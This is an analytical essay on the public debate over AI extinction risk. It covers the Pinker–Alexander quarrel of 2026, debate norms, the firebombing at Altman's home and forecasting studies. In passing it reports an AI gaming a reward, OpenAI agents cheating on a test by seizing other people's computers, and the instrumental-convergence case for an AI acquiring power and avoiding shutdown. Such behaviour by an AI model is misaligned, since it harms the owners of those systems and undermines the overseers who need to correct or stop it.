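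Researchers can test some of the worry on weak systems, and did so before Yudkowsky wrote about it. A commenter who wanted to deny him credit for predicting modern failures described a 1998 experiment in which researchers trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for moving towards a goal but did not penalise it for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point. Such results support the general claim that training can produce behaviour nobody wanted, but they fall far short of showing that the result will be fatal.

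The two sides also disagreed about comparing AI training to evolution. Yudkowsky and Soares compare it to natural selection, which favoured eating well and produced creatures that love ice cream. Barnett and colleagues answered that natural selection can change only the genome, while gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a neural network during training, acts on every connection in the network. They concluded that trainers have far finer control. A commenter objected that trainers don't choose the connections, but only a simple score and a rule for updating the network, both of which would easily fit into DNA. The objection seems right about the controls engineers use today, though it doesn't follow that the results are as unpredictable as evolution's.

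Hanson and Yudkowsky's old disagreement also appears here. Barnett and colleagues think people can make AI safe as they did cars and planes, by finding and fixing the faults in each version. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that nobody can test a solution on an AI strong enough to kill everyone until it is too late to fix. The essay points to a middle ground, occupied by Microsoft, for example, which is too powerful to switch off easily but too weak to conquer the world. It argues that AIs will pass through a similar stage, during which people can learn from their mistakes. That stage could be long if capability rises over many years across many companies, but it might last only a few weeks in the kind of explosion Yudkowsky described in 2008. Yudkowsky and Soares think slow growth wouldn't help much, and compare AIs to captive dragons that all turn on their owners once grown. Whether slow growth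 would help depends on whether the faults of early systems resemble those of mature ones closely enough for the same fixes to work.

Several commenters thought the essay had argued against a weak version of the case for doom. One of them, Tristan, found the case fairly convincing but not the book's presentation of it. He wrote that the case doesn't depend on an AI having alien goals. In the version he attributed to Bostrom, a superintelligence that pursues anything short of the full range of human preferences would be disastrous, and nobody knows how to specify those preferences. Barnett and colleagues had said that no single text represents everyone worried about AI, so he thought they should have looked for the best argument available.

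Yarrow Bouchard, who had suggested reposting the essay, answered that the book was supposed to be Yudkowsky and Soares's most careful and up-to-date statement. Removing the alien goals would produce a different argument, which they would probably reject. That is a complete defence of the essay as a review of the book. But the essay ends by judging which future risks from AI are plausible, and its authors needed to answer Bostrom's version as well to support that judgement.

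## The exchange between Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander in 2026

In the autumn of 2026, Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander, who admired each other's work, quarrelled in public about whether AI could kill everyone. Pinker is a Harvard psychologist known for his books on language, the mind and human progress. Alexander is a psychiatrist, blogger and co-author of *AI 2027*, the scenario that Landau-Taylor criticised. Alexander accused Pinker of personal attacks, and Pinker replied that Alexander was taking criticism of an idea personally.

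Pinker and Alexander had been generous to each other before. In *A typical essay by Scott Alexander is deeper, better reasoned, better referenced*, a post complaining about the New York Times's treatment of Alexander, Pinker (2021) ranked his essays above 99% of opinion pieces in the mainstream media. Two years earlier, Alexander had told readers who lost respect for Pinker over his remarks on AI that respect was the wrong thing to think about, and that they should treat him as "a black box" that produces arguments, keeping the good ones and rejecting the rest (reproduced on the quotation page *Steven Pinker*).

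### What Pinker had said before

In 2008 Pinker told *IEEE Spectrum* that there was "not the slightest reason" to believe in a coming Singularity. He argued that imagining a future is no evidence that it is likely. That is a fair reply to anyone who offers a vivid story as proof, but "not the slightest" goes too far, because I. J. Good had given an argument as well as describing a future.

Pinker discussed human extinction in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. He argued that people who fear AI confuse intelligence with a wish for power. He also thought AI was like other technologies, which engineers test before use and keep adjusting for safety.

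In 2022 Pinker and Alexander took opposite sides in a long argument, partly by email, about whether language models would keep getting better as companies made them larger. Aaronson (2022) described the two sides in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*. Pinker, Marcus, the computer scientist Ernest Davis and, on the whole, the writer Douglas Hofstadter were more impressed by the blunders of GPT-3, OpenAI's model at the time. Alexander and Scott Aaronson, also a computer scientist, were more impressed by what it could do. Pinker later said his exchange with Aaronson had been mainly about whether intelligence is a single quantity. In *Steven Pinker and Scott Aaronson debate the nature of intelligence and superintelligence* (New Savanna, 2022), a blogger who had joined the argument sympathised with Pinker and traced his view to his research on regular and irregular verbs, from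 which he had learned to ask what mechanism is responsible.

By 2023 Pinker was also criticising the people who worried about existential risk. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes him as saying that their discussions were "unmoored" from biology, psychology, real AI and the history of technology. He said they shared a "bad epistemic habit" with parts of the Rationality and effective altruism movements, that of starting with a couple of assumptions and then reasoning abstractly, adding one dubious assumption after another. The blogger called this harsh but said his own view was not far from it.

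A long chain of assumptions deserves suspicion, but how much depends on how likely each assumption is. If a conclusion needs seven steps, and each is 80% likely given the ones before it, the conclusion is about 21% likely. At 50% per step, the conclusion is less than 1% likely. Alexander puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction at around 20%, so he could accept Pinker's description of the reasoning and still be worried. To argue for a lower figure, Pinker would have to say which steps are weak.

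Pinker's arguments persuaded some people. After arguing that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns, the writer Richard Hanania discussed the subject with Pinker by email. In *Pinker on alignment and intelligence*, Hanania called Pinker and Hanson two of the smartest "anti-doomers" alive and wrote that talking to them had shifted his views quite a bit.

### The challenge and the two letters

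Alexander issued his challenge twelve days after Coxon resigned from Anthropic, when fear of AI had become national news. Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* reports that Barack Obama was urging Democrats to focus on AI risk and that Amodei had called for a coordinated slowdown. Pinker had been posting about the subject on social media.

On 20 September Alexander wrote on X that Pinker had done enough "calling us paranoid and preposterous" and should now defend his position against someone who would push back. He offered to debate Pinker anywhere, with an audience vote and money at stake. In another post that day, Alexander wrote that Pinker had contributed to the public discussion by saying, or boosting others who said, that people fear AI only because they are male, that nobody can trust them because they lead "unconventional lifestyles", that their beliefs are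 insensitive to people worried about nearer risks, that they are paranoid, and that everyone should laugh them out of the room.

Six days later, Pinker (2026) replied in the online magazine Quillette with *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*. He compared the challenge to a duel and said he would fire his pistol into the ground. He called formal debates a spectator sport that reduces a complicated issue to two sides and rewards clever put-downs. He had taken part in only one, with Matt Ridley against Malcolm Gladwell and Alain de Botton, and didn't find it edifying, although his side won. He shared Alexander's liking for bets but thought people should bet on verifiable predictions, not on how an audience votes.

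Pinker apologised for any offence he had accidentally caused and praised Alexander's integrity. He denied ever having criticised Alexander publicly, let alone called him paranoid. But he stood by his view that most scenarios of AI doom are "preposterous", and asked Alexander not to confuse an attack on an idea with an attack on a person.

Alexander answered with an open letter of his own. He agreed that live debates are a bad way to find the truth and said he had never proposed one for that purpose. He joked that he had wanted a duel, but California law forbids them. He called Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable" and wrote that it would be satisfying to read Pinker's words to him on a stage, ask "Really? Really?" after each sentence and watch him squirm. He promised to answer Pinker's arguments first, "out of obligation", and to attack his honour afterwards.

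### The arguments about AI

Pinker had objected that doom scenarios treat intelligence as a single quantity. Alexander replied that he didn't need a theory of intelligence. GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, and he expects GPT-9 to be more intelligent than GPT-6. If this continues, AI will at some point pass human intelligence. He accepted that progress will eventually level off, but said nobody has a compelling argument for it to do so at today's level or just below the human level.

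This is a good reply to the claim that AI is about to stop improving. It is a weaker argument for superintelligence, because having no reason to expect a ceiling just below human level is not evidence that the ceiling is far above it. One possible reason for a ceiling near our level is that language models learn largely from text that people wrote. Their results in mathematics suggest that they can surpass their sources where a computer can check the answers, but those results are weaker evidence about fields where checking takes years.

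Alexander's argument requires only ordinary progress, of the kind that led from GPT-2 to GPT-6, not an intelligence explosion. He could therefore be right even if each improvement in AI is harder to find than the last. Showing that Pinker is wrong on this point would not show that an intelligence explosion will happen.

Pinker also argued that doom scenarios confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate, according to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese summary of a report by The Decoder. His example was the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that is told to make paperclips and sacrifices humanity to make more. He had made the same point in 2022, when he mocked the idea that an intelligent tool would develop "an alpha-male lust for domination". A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* was saddened that Pinker had argued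 about AI for years without showing any familiarity with instrumental convergence.

Instrumental convergence is the idea that systems with very different goals have some of the same reasons to act. An AI whose goal is to keep a website running, for example, can do this better if it has more computers and nobody switches it off. It therefore has a reason to gain power even if power is not a goal in itself. Singal explains in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* that the paperclip story is meant to illustrate this, because doomers have long argued that a machine could kill us without malice.

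Pinker's argument therefore works against films about resentful robots but misses the main reason that people like Alexander give. The break-in at Hugging Face in July provides some evidence for that reason. According to Noahpinion, OpenAI's agents were trying to cheat on a test, so they took control of other people's computers for a goal that had nothing to do with domination. But a system can have a reason to seek power and still have stronger reasons not to. The paperclip maximiser pursues a single goal without limit, as the Chinese summary points out, and an AI trained to respect many constraints might stop long before it harmed anyone. The break-in shows that today's constraints can fail, but not that such a failure would lead to extinction.

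Pinker's remaining complaint was that talk of doom does not help with the dangers he takes seriously, which are bioterrorism, cyberattacks and AI agents without proper restraints. He thinks careful safety engineering would help, backed by independent oversight, accountability and human control. But the warnings could have bad effects and still be true. The events of that September also count somewhat against his complaint. Coxon's warning was about extinction, and within days politicians who had shown little interest in AI safety were calling for regulation. It is still unknown whether this will make AI safer.

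### Pinker's concessions and Alexander's list

According to the same summary, Pinker conceded in his letter that he had underestimated how capable large language models would become and had not expected AI companies to release their products so recklessly. Either Pinker or The Decoder added that, ironically, many of the people driving the race to release came from the community that had warned about the risks.

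Pinker's admission about recklessness weakens his position more than the one about language models. In 2018 he relied on engineers to test AI before using it and to make it safe as they went along. If companies release systems recklessly, that reassurance fails regardless of how intelligence works. His call for independent oversight suggests he no longer expects companies to test AI and make it safe without supervision.

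In his letter, Alexander went through the forecasts one by one. He wrote that at each stage, beginning with GPT-2 in 2019, Pinker seemed to have thought it implausible that AI would get much more intelligent. In the 2022 argument, Marcus had noticed that GPT-2 and GPT-3 could not say how many trophies are on a table after someone puts down two and then adds another. Alexander predicted that larger models would overcome such failures, and Pinker guessed that they wouldn't. GPT-4 could do the sum. In 2023 Pinker pointed out that AI systems could not work out that a person alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and he doubted that the technology would "improve exponentially".

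Such a list is a fair reply if it bears on the argument in dispute, and most of this one does. Pinker used his view of intelligence to predict what language models would fail to do, so their later success is evidence against that view, or at least against how he applied it. The errors were also all underestimates, and by Laplace's rule, three underestimates in a row would make the next forecast 80% likely to be too low. That figure overstates Alexander's case, because he chose the examples and the three forecasts come from one opinion that Pinker repeated. The last forecast is also hard to call wrong, because whether AI has improved exponentially depends on the scale used to measure it, as it does with chess ratings.

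But Pinker had already admitted the general mistake in the letter Alexander was answering, so the list mostly shows how long he had been making it. The list also has little to do with his argument about domination, since someone can be badly wrong about whether GPT-4 will add two and one and still be right that intelligence need not come with a desire for power.

### Whether either man attacked the person

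The items on Alexander's list of complaints differ in kind. Saying that people fear AI because they are male, or that their way of life makes them untrustworthy, is an ad hominem argument. So is calling them paranoid, since that explains their belief by a defect in their minds. The complaint about insensitivity concerns the belief itself, but only its effect on others, not its truth. "Preposterous" is a judgment of a claim, which Pinker was entitled to make, but the word is not evidence for that judgment.

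Pinker answered a narrower charge than the one Alexander made. He said he had never called Alexander names, but Alexander had complained about attacks on a whole group, including some by other people that Pinker had reposted. A person who reposts a sneer at men who worry about AI has helped to spread a personal attack, even if it names nobody. But Alexander summarised the offending messages, quoted only two words of them, and didn't separate what Pinker had written from what he had reposted, so nobody could check the accusation from Alexander's post alone.

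The complaint about men may come partly from Pinker's line about an alpha-male lust for domination. If so, Alexander was being unfair, because the line ridicules a motive that people imagine in machines. Pinker's 2023 remarks support Alexander better. In them, Pinker said that the people worried about AI shared both a bad habit and "membership" with the Rationality and effective altruism movements. Only the habit is relevant to whether their reasoning is sound, and he seems to have mentioned the membership just to make them look worse.

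Alexander's wish to see Pinker squirm is harder to judge because he was partly joking. He had accused Pinker of using personal attacks in place of arguments, and he did not do the same, since he dealt with Pinker's case before turning to Pinker's honour. It is also fair to confront a public intellectual with his own words. But Alexander said openly that he wanted to humiliate an opponent and that finding the truth had not been the purpose of the debate, whereas on X he had presented the challenge as a way to make Pinker answer criticism. A reader of the letter could reasonably conclude that Pinker had been right to refuse.

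Alexander also broke his own 2019 advice to treat thinkers as black boxes when he impugned Pinker's honour. He could answer that he was writing then about Pinker's mistakes, and that insults to other people are a different matter. That distinction is reasonable, but it supports asking Pinker to withdraw particular posts more than it supports humiliating him publicly.

### The November reply

Pinker published a much longer answer on 23 November. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) is named after Tom Lehrer's comic song about nuclear war. Its first section, headed "Really? Really?", begins with a passage from *AI 2027* in which an AI releases biological weapons in mid-2030, kills nearly everyone and hunts down the survivors with drones. Pinker noted that Alexander puts the chance of extinction by AI between one in five and one in three, which makes it more likely than Marco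 Rubio winning the Republican nomination in 2028.

Pinker then wrote that Alexander had given no dates, but that the authors' most likely year was 2027, only about six weeks away. In context this reads as though they expected extinction in 2027. But 2027 was their most likely year for the arrival of AGI, and the passage Pinker had just quoted puts the killing three years later. He mentioned that their median estimates were later, but not what the estimates were for.

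The passage is also an odd choice for ridicule, because it combines biological weapons and an unrestrained AI agent, two dangers that Pinker himself takes seriously. He and Alexander disagree about whether such an agent would try to kill everyone and whether it could succeed, and comparing the scene to a comic song doesn't help a reader answer either question.

Pinker dismissed estimates of the chance of doom as "moods with decimal points", a phrase that Robbins (2026) quotes with approval in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*. Alexander's figures look like rough judgements. He said 20% in June, Pinker gives a range that reaches 33%, and Robbins puts him at 25 to 30%. But calling doom "preposterous" is also a rough judgement, because it implies a probability near zero, which needs as much support as 20% does. Noahpinion cites a survey of thousands of AI researchers, published in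 2024, in which the average estimate for extinction or something similarly bad was between 15% and 20% and the median was 5 to 10%. Those researchers may be mistaken, but Alexander's estimate is not far from their average.

### How others reacted

Robert Wright, whose book about AI has a chapter on Pinker, discussed the quarrel with Liron Shapira in the autumn, before Pinker's second reply. Shapira's *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright* lists segments of their podcast titled "Does Pinker Owe Us a Debate?" and "Pinker vs. Instrumental Convergence".

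Someone who tells a large audience that a fear is preposterous owes the people who have that fear an answer to their best argument, but he can give it in writing, so Pinker had no obligation to appear on a stage. By late November he had written an essay that Quillette estimated would take 52 minutes to read, so it is hard to accuse him of avoiding the dispute.

Michael Shermer, who runs *Skeptic* magazine, took Pinker's side. He interviewed Pinker on 27 November under the title *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up* (Shermer, 2026) and introduced him as someone who thinks the arguments of people building AI deserve much more scrutiny.

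Hollis Robbins graded both men on the same day, in a parody written in the voice of the novelist Ayn Rand. Her Rand gives Pinker a point for calling intelligence a mechanism, but takes half of it back because he needed fifty pages. Alexander gets a point for defending the use of calculation at all. Rand also asks what the machine is supposed to be smarter at, and answers that it perceives nothing and cannot form concepts. The question is good, but the answer assumes what Pinker would have to prove.

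Her Rand also observes that the two men agree on more than they admit. Both think AI is dangerous and want governments to regulate it, and neither wants to ban it. This is mostly right, but it leaves out that Alexander wants an international agreement to slow AI development, which goes further than the oversight and accountability Pinker called for in September.

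## Proposed rules for the debate and evidence on whether they work

Pinker and Alexander each thought the other had broken a rule. Pinker wanted people to keep criticism of an idea separate from criticism of whoever holds it. Alexander wanted anyone who calls a fear preposterous to answer someone who has it. Others have proposed rules, some for debates about AI and some for arguments in general, and a few studies give an idea of what happens when people follow them.

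### What the rules ask for

The most familiar rule is civility. During a quarrel among psychologists about failed replications, the research-methods blog Data Colada made this rule practical by advising people not to label others, not to infer their motives, and to contact them before publishing. The psychologist Susan Fiske had written about "methodological terrorists" and "self-appointed data police". The blogger sent her a draft of his reply, and she asked him to make clear that the piece in circulation was a draft she was going to revise. Contacting an opponent can therefore prevent mistakes as well as hurt feelings. If Myers had contacted Kurzweil, he could have learned that Kurzweil denied predicting a reverse-engineered brain within ten years.

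Luke Thorburn and his co-authors applied the advice about labels to AI in *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023). They described a feud between people who worry about present harms, such as biased algorithms, and people who worry about uncontrollable AI. They objected to most of the usual names for the two camps. "Near term" makes one camp sound short-sighted, while "long term" can sound like a boast about foresight. Using "safety" only for the risk of extinction implies that discrimination doesn't threaten people's safety. They also thought that sorting everyone into two camps makes a conflict worse, because it leaves fewer people who could surprise their own side by agreeing with the other.

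"Steelmanning" means answering the strongest version of a view, even if your opponent never stated it. It is the opposite of attacking a straw man. The purpose is to find out whether the view is true, since refuting a poor argument for it leaves the better arguments unanswered.

Under a related rule, you must state your opponent's view so well that he accepts your statement. The philosopher Daniel Dennett recommended doing this before making any criticism, and credited the advice to the game theorist Anatol Rapoport. In 2011 the economist Bryan Caplan turned the idea into the "ideological Turing test", in which you write a defence of a view you reject and judges try to tell it apart from defences written by people who believe it. The test catches misunderstandings that critics rarely notice by themselves. For example, a sceptic who wrote that superintelligent machines will kill us because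 they resent us would probably fail.

*Logical rudeness* (Suber, 1987) discusses people whose theory explains away anyone who rejects it. Pw201's LessWrong entry of the same name quotes Suber's list of types. In the main type, people dismiss their critics by applying a theory of error or insanity to them. In another, they treat criticism as "behavior to be explained rather than answered". People can do this while being perfectly polite. A psychoanalyst does it if he takes a patient's doubts about psychoanalysis as a symptom. A proponent of the Singularity does it if he puts every doubt down to a fear of being surpassed, and a sceptic does it if he puts every argument for the Singularity down to a longing for heaven.

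Suber did not think that logical rudeness makes a theory false. It protects the believer from having to change his mind, but the theory can still be refuted, or can still be right. He also warned that refusing to listen to someone for being logically rude is itself logically rude.

Yudkowsky later used the term more broadly. In his blog post *Logical Rudeness*, it covers anything that ruins the exchange of arguments, whether or not anyone shouts. Replacing a refuted reason with another counts unless the person admits that the first one failed, because it wastes the work of whoever refuted it.

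Disclosure of interests is meant to help people who must rely on someone's word. In *Will AI Kill You?*, a column defending people who worry about AI, the journalist Singal disclosed that he donates to effective altruist causes, knows some of the people involved and might be biased. He then argued that their unusual lifestyles are no reason to reject their claims. Readers can check that argument without trusting him, so the disclosure matters more for his descriptions of these people.

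Some evidence suggests that disclosing a conflict of interest can backfire. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people guessed the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Advisers who earned more for accurate guesses suggested about $16 on average. Those who earned more for high guesses suggested about $20 when this incentive was not disclosed and about $24 when it was. Disclosure seems to have made the advisers feel freer to exaggerate, and the guessers did not discount the advice enough to compensate. Estimating the value of coins is very different from judging a warning about extinction, but the result is a reason not to assume that declaring an interest removes its influence.

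*Countering Superintelligence Misinformation* (Baum, 2018) proposed measures for institutions as well as individual debaters. In the *October Newsletter* of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, the think tank he directs, Seth Baum explained that psychologists had found misinformation hard to correct once people believe it, so he focused more on stopping it from spreading. His proposals included educating prominent speakers, damaging the reputations of people who spread misinformation, steering journalists towards constructive debates, and warning audiences about misleading claims before they meet them.

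Later research was a little more encouraging. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter (2019) tested corrections on 52 political issues with more than 10,000 people and found almost no sign that being corrected made people believe a false claim more strongly.

Baum's measures work well for claims that anyone can look up, such as a claim about what *AI 2027* predicted for 2027, but much less well for forecasts. In 2011, Allen and Greaves's view that capable AI would first require a science of human thought was respectable, and anyone who denied it might have seemed to be spreading misinformation. Most of that view has since turned out to be wrong.

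### Where the rules conflict

A critic who answers the strongest version of a view may no longer be answering what the opponent said. Barnett and colleagues faced this problem when they reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book rather than the version of the argument that some readers found better. A critic can answer both, but has to tell readers which one he is answering at each point.

Candid criticism of a bad argument often sounds like an insult. Sometimes this is easy to fix, as Pinker could by deleting the word "preposterous" without losing any of his reasons. But some criticisms hurt however gently they are phrased, such as pointing out that a forecaster's last five dates have all passed, or that an author has misread the study he relies on. Readers need this information to decide whom to trust, so a civility rule that forbade it would make the debate worse. Philosophers have the same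 problem, and MacLachlan (2021), in *Rude Inquiry*, observed that they had recently written a good deal about civility but very little about politeness in their own arguments.

Thorburn and his co-authors wrote that people in one camp had dismissed the other camp's concerns as dumb. They withheld the reference, along with several others, to protect individuals and keep attention on the overall pattern. This was considerate, but readers can't check whether anyone said that or whether the remark was typical. Alexander's complaint about Pinker's posts was hard to check for much the same reason.

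People also disagree about what counts as rude. Thorburn and his co-authors had heard of AI safety researchers who went to AI ethics conferences and asked people directly why they dismissed the risk of uncontrollable AI. The people they questioned felt interrogated, though such bluntness may be normal among safety researchers, and asking for someone's reasons is a good way to find their best argument.

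The advice against inferring motives can conflict with efforts to stop misinformation. Baum (2018), in *Superintelligence Skepticism As A Political Tool*, considered whether companies might promote doubt about superintelligence for profit, as tobacco companies once promoted doubt about the dangers of smoking. He thought most scepticism so far was honest. The history of tobacco shows that it can be worth asking who pays for doubt, but this has to be done in addition to answering the sceptic. Using the question to avoid an answer would be the offence that Suber described.

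### The attack on Sam Altman's home

The argument about rules became much more serious in April 2026. At about 4 a.m. on 10 April, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco and set fire to an outside gate (CP24, *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home*, 2026). Less than an hour later, Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, allegedly arrived at OpenAI's headquarters three miles away and threatened to burn it down. Security staff said he tried to hit the glass doors with a chair (Henrys, *Man charged with attempted murder after Molotov cocktail thrown at home*). Police arrested him there with a jug of kerosene and a lighter, and nobody was hurt.

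He was also carrying a document about AI. One section was titled "Some more words on the matter of our impending extinction", and in another passage he wrote that if he was going to advocate killing, "I must lead by example". ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that, according to prosecutors, the document included names and addresses of AI executives.

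San Francisco prosecutors charged him with attempted murder, attempted arson and other crimes, and federal prosecutors brought charges over the firebomb. An FBI official called the attack "planned, targeted and extremely serious", according to SFist's *Young Man Who Allegedly Came From Texas to Kill Sam Altman* (2026). His public defender disputed this, calling it "a property crime at best" in Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026).

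The man accused of attacking Sam Altman's home pleaded not guilty on 5 May (Rodriguez, 2026, *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty*). In June police were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout and who they thought might have helped him (Maxwell, 2026, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*). In July his lawyer said he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time of the attack and was receiving treatment. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August.

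Two days after the fire, someone fired a shot from a moving car near the house. The Advocate's *Texas suspect charged in firebombing* reports that police arrested two suspects for negligently discharging a gun, an offense that doesn't require intent to shoot anyone. Some people had taken the shot for a copycat attack.

Altman responded with a blog post in which he wrote that he had "underestimated the power of words and narratives", after mentioning an "incendiary article" that SFist took to be a critical New Yorker profile of him. He asked everyone to calm their language and tactics so that there would be "fewer explosions in fewer homes". But he also wrote that fear about AI is justified and that much of the criticism of his industry comes from sincere concern.

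### Whether warnings of extinction incite violence

Others blamed the people who give the warnings. *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026) ran under a headline that called the suspect "a 20-year-old AI doomer". The critics mainly cited a March 2023 article in *Time* magazine in which Yudkowsky called for an international ban on training very powerful AI. He wrote that governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" if a country outside the agreement was building a large computing cluster. He also thought that nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs. At the time, the investor Marc Andreessen and others cited the word "airstrike" as proof that the movement was violent.

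Yudkowsky replied in 2023 that he had proposed a treaty that states would back with force, as they do laws, and had not asked individuals to attack anyone. Shapira, who belongs to the campaign group PauseAI, gave the same defence in an emergency episode of his podcast after the attack. He asked what countries should do when someone breaks a treaty, if not enforce it. His guest Steven Balik, a short seller who writes about technology stocks, answered that he would call Yudkowsky an "esoterrorist" if Yudkowsky was going to mention airstrikes. Shapira objected that this label was inflammatory too.

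Yudkowsky and Shapira are right that the article recommends force by governments under a treaty, and that nothing in the airstrike passage tells a reader to attack an executive. But the article still calls for violence under some conditions, and critics may reasonably think that risking nuclear war to stop a training run is reckless. That objection is to the policy and doesn't depend on the attack on Altman's house.

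A better argument for the critics is that if you convince people that everyone will soon die, some of them may conclude that almost anything is justified to prevent it, whatever you say about treaties. The suspect's document partly supports this, since he connected extinction with killing in it. But the passages that Henrys and The Advocate quote don't mention Yudkowsky or airstrikes. His lawyer told the Associated Press (2026) that he had been publicly advocating peaceful measures against the danger of AI and that a mental health crisis explained what he did. If she is right, fear of AI may have determined whom he attacked more than whether he became violent. She is paid to defend him, though, and no court had ruled on the question by July.

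PauseAI told the authorities that the young man was not a member but had posted on its Discord chat server two years earlier, according to SFist. Shapira called him a member only in the loose sense that he had joined the server and written about 30 messages. Shapira said that when the young man hinted at taking matters into his own hands, others told him clearly that the group did not do that, but admitted he couldn't remember the exact words. Geo News' *Molotov cocktail thrown at Sam Altman's home* reports that the organisers of recent protests for a pause also disavowed violence. This counts against the charge that PauseAI encouraged him, but it doesn't show that the wider talk of extinction had no effect on him.

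Researchers can't tell from one attack whether the warnings raised the risk of violence. Suppose attacks like this happen once every two years on average without the warnings, and once a year with them. The chance of exactly one attack in a given year is then about 30% without the warnings and 37% with them, so seeing one is only slightly more likely if the warnings double the risk. Researchers would need many more cases, or a comparison with other movements whose members expect a catastrophe.

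People who give the warnings can tell anyone tempted by violence that it wouldn't work. Burning one company's office would leave its competitors running and turn the public against the cause, whereas a treaty could in principle stop all the companies. They can easily add this to a warning without lowering their honest estimate of the danger, though it may do little to deter a person in psychosis. If the warnings do make attacks more likely, that is a serious drawback of giving them, but it has no bearing on whether a superintelligence would kill us.

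### What happened when forecasters tried to persuade one another

Bringing opponents together under good conditions is one way to test whether good manners lead to agreement. The Forecasting Research Institute did this from June to October 2022 with 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers, and 89 "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting contests. The participants estimated the chance of various disasters by 2100, first alone and then in teams, where they had to explain their reasoning and try to persuade people who disagreed. The institute offered prizes for good forecasts and good explanations.

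They persuaded very few people. At the end, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, the figures were 12% and about 2%. The organisers said the most pressing question for future work was why the two groups had persuaded each other so little.

In 2025 the institute checked some of the short-term forecasts. The superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts had given it 8.6%. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. Both groups had underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more. This is a reason to trust the superforecasters' low estimates of AI risk somewhat less, but a weak one, because the institute found no clear link between participants' short-term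 accuracy and how much danger they expected by 2100.

The institute tried again in 2023 with a smaller and more intensive project, which it called an adversarial collaboration. It chose 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were not. The worried ones were all experts, while most of the sceptics were superforecasters. For eight weeks they read material, talked to experts and discussed their disagreement with help from moderators. The sceptics typically put in about 80 hours and the worried group about 31. Both sides estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation by 2100:

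| Group | Median forecast before | Median forecast after |
|---|---|---|
| Worried about AI | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The gap shrank by about a fifth, almost entirely because the worried group moved. Each side had 11 people, so one or two people changing their minds could produce a shift of that size. The institute concluded that neither side had moved substantially towards the other.

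The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about the longer term. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap of roughly 20 percentage points by only about one point. The two sides agreed much more about the distant future. Over the next thousand years, the median worried participant gave a 40% chance that AI would do severe harm to humanity, through extinction, a large fall in population or widespread misery. The median sceptic gave 30%. So a good part of their dispute was about how soon and in what way AI would be dangerous, rather than whether it would be.

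These projects are good evidence that insults are not the main reason for the disagreement. The participants had time, money and a reason to listen, and they still ended up far apart. But neither project can show how much civility helps, because neither had a comparison group that argued rudely. The same people might have moved further apart on social media. Restating the other side's view may be worthwhile even if nobody changes their mind, since the smaller project revealed where the two sides differed.

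### The Munk Debate

A public debate gives people much less time. On 22 June 2023 an audience in Toronto heard four AI researchers debate whether AI research and development poses an existential threat. Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark argued that it does, and Melanie Mitchell and Yann LeCun argued that it doesn't. The share of the audience who agreed with the motion fell from 67% before the debate to 64% afterwards. The side that gains votes wins a Munk Debate, so Mitchell and LeCun won, although most of the audience still disagreed with them.

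The result is weak evidence about the arguments, and even weaker evidence about how the debaters' manners affected the vote. The electronic voting failed at the end, so the organisers collected the second vote by email, and a change of three points could easily come from a difference in who replied. The totals also don't show how many people changed their minds. The result would be the same if 3% moved to the sceptical side and nobody moved the other way, or if 20% moved to the sceptical side and 17% moved the other way. The audience heard only one debate, so nobody knows how it would have voted after a ruder or gentler one.

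Pinker debated in the same series in 2015. His side won by raising its share of the vote from 71% to 73%, which supports his doubts about audience votes as a test of truth.

### Experiments on rude comments

The best-known experiment on insults and technology comes from *The "Nasty Effect"*, a 2014 paper by Ashley Anderson and colleagues. They gave 1,183 Americans the same balanced blog post about the possible benefits and risks of silver nanoparticles. Below the post, some people saw civil comments and others saw comments with insults, such as calling anyone who disagreed an idiot. Everyone then rated how risky nanotechnology was.

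Rude comments seemed to polarize readers, though they did not make people as a whole more or less worried. The difference in perceived risk between people who supported nanotechnology and people who didn't was larger among those who had read the insults. There was a similar pattern for more and less religious readers. When *Popular Science* closed the comment sections on its website in September 2013, it cited the research, which had already appeared online.

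That was a lot of weight to put on one study. When there is no overall effect, researchers can sometimes find one in a subgroup by chance, especially if they test several. Most later experiments changed the topic or the outcome, so we can't use them to judge whether the original result holds. In one from 2016, Leonie Rösner, Stephan Winter and Nicole Krämer found that rude comments gave readers more hostile thoughts but did not make them angrier or make their own comments ruder. This suggests that insults may spread less easily than people fear, at least after a few minutes of reading.

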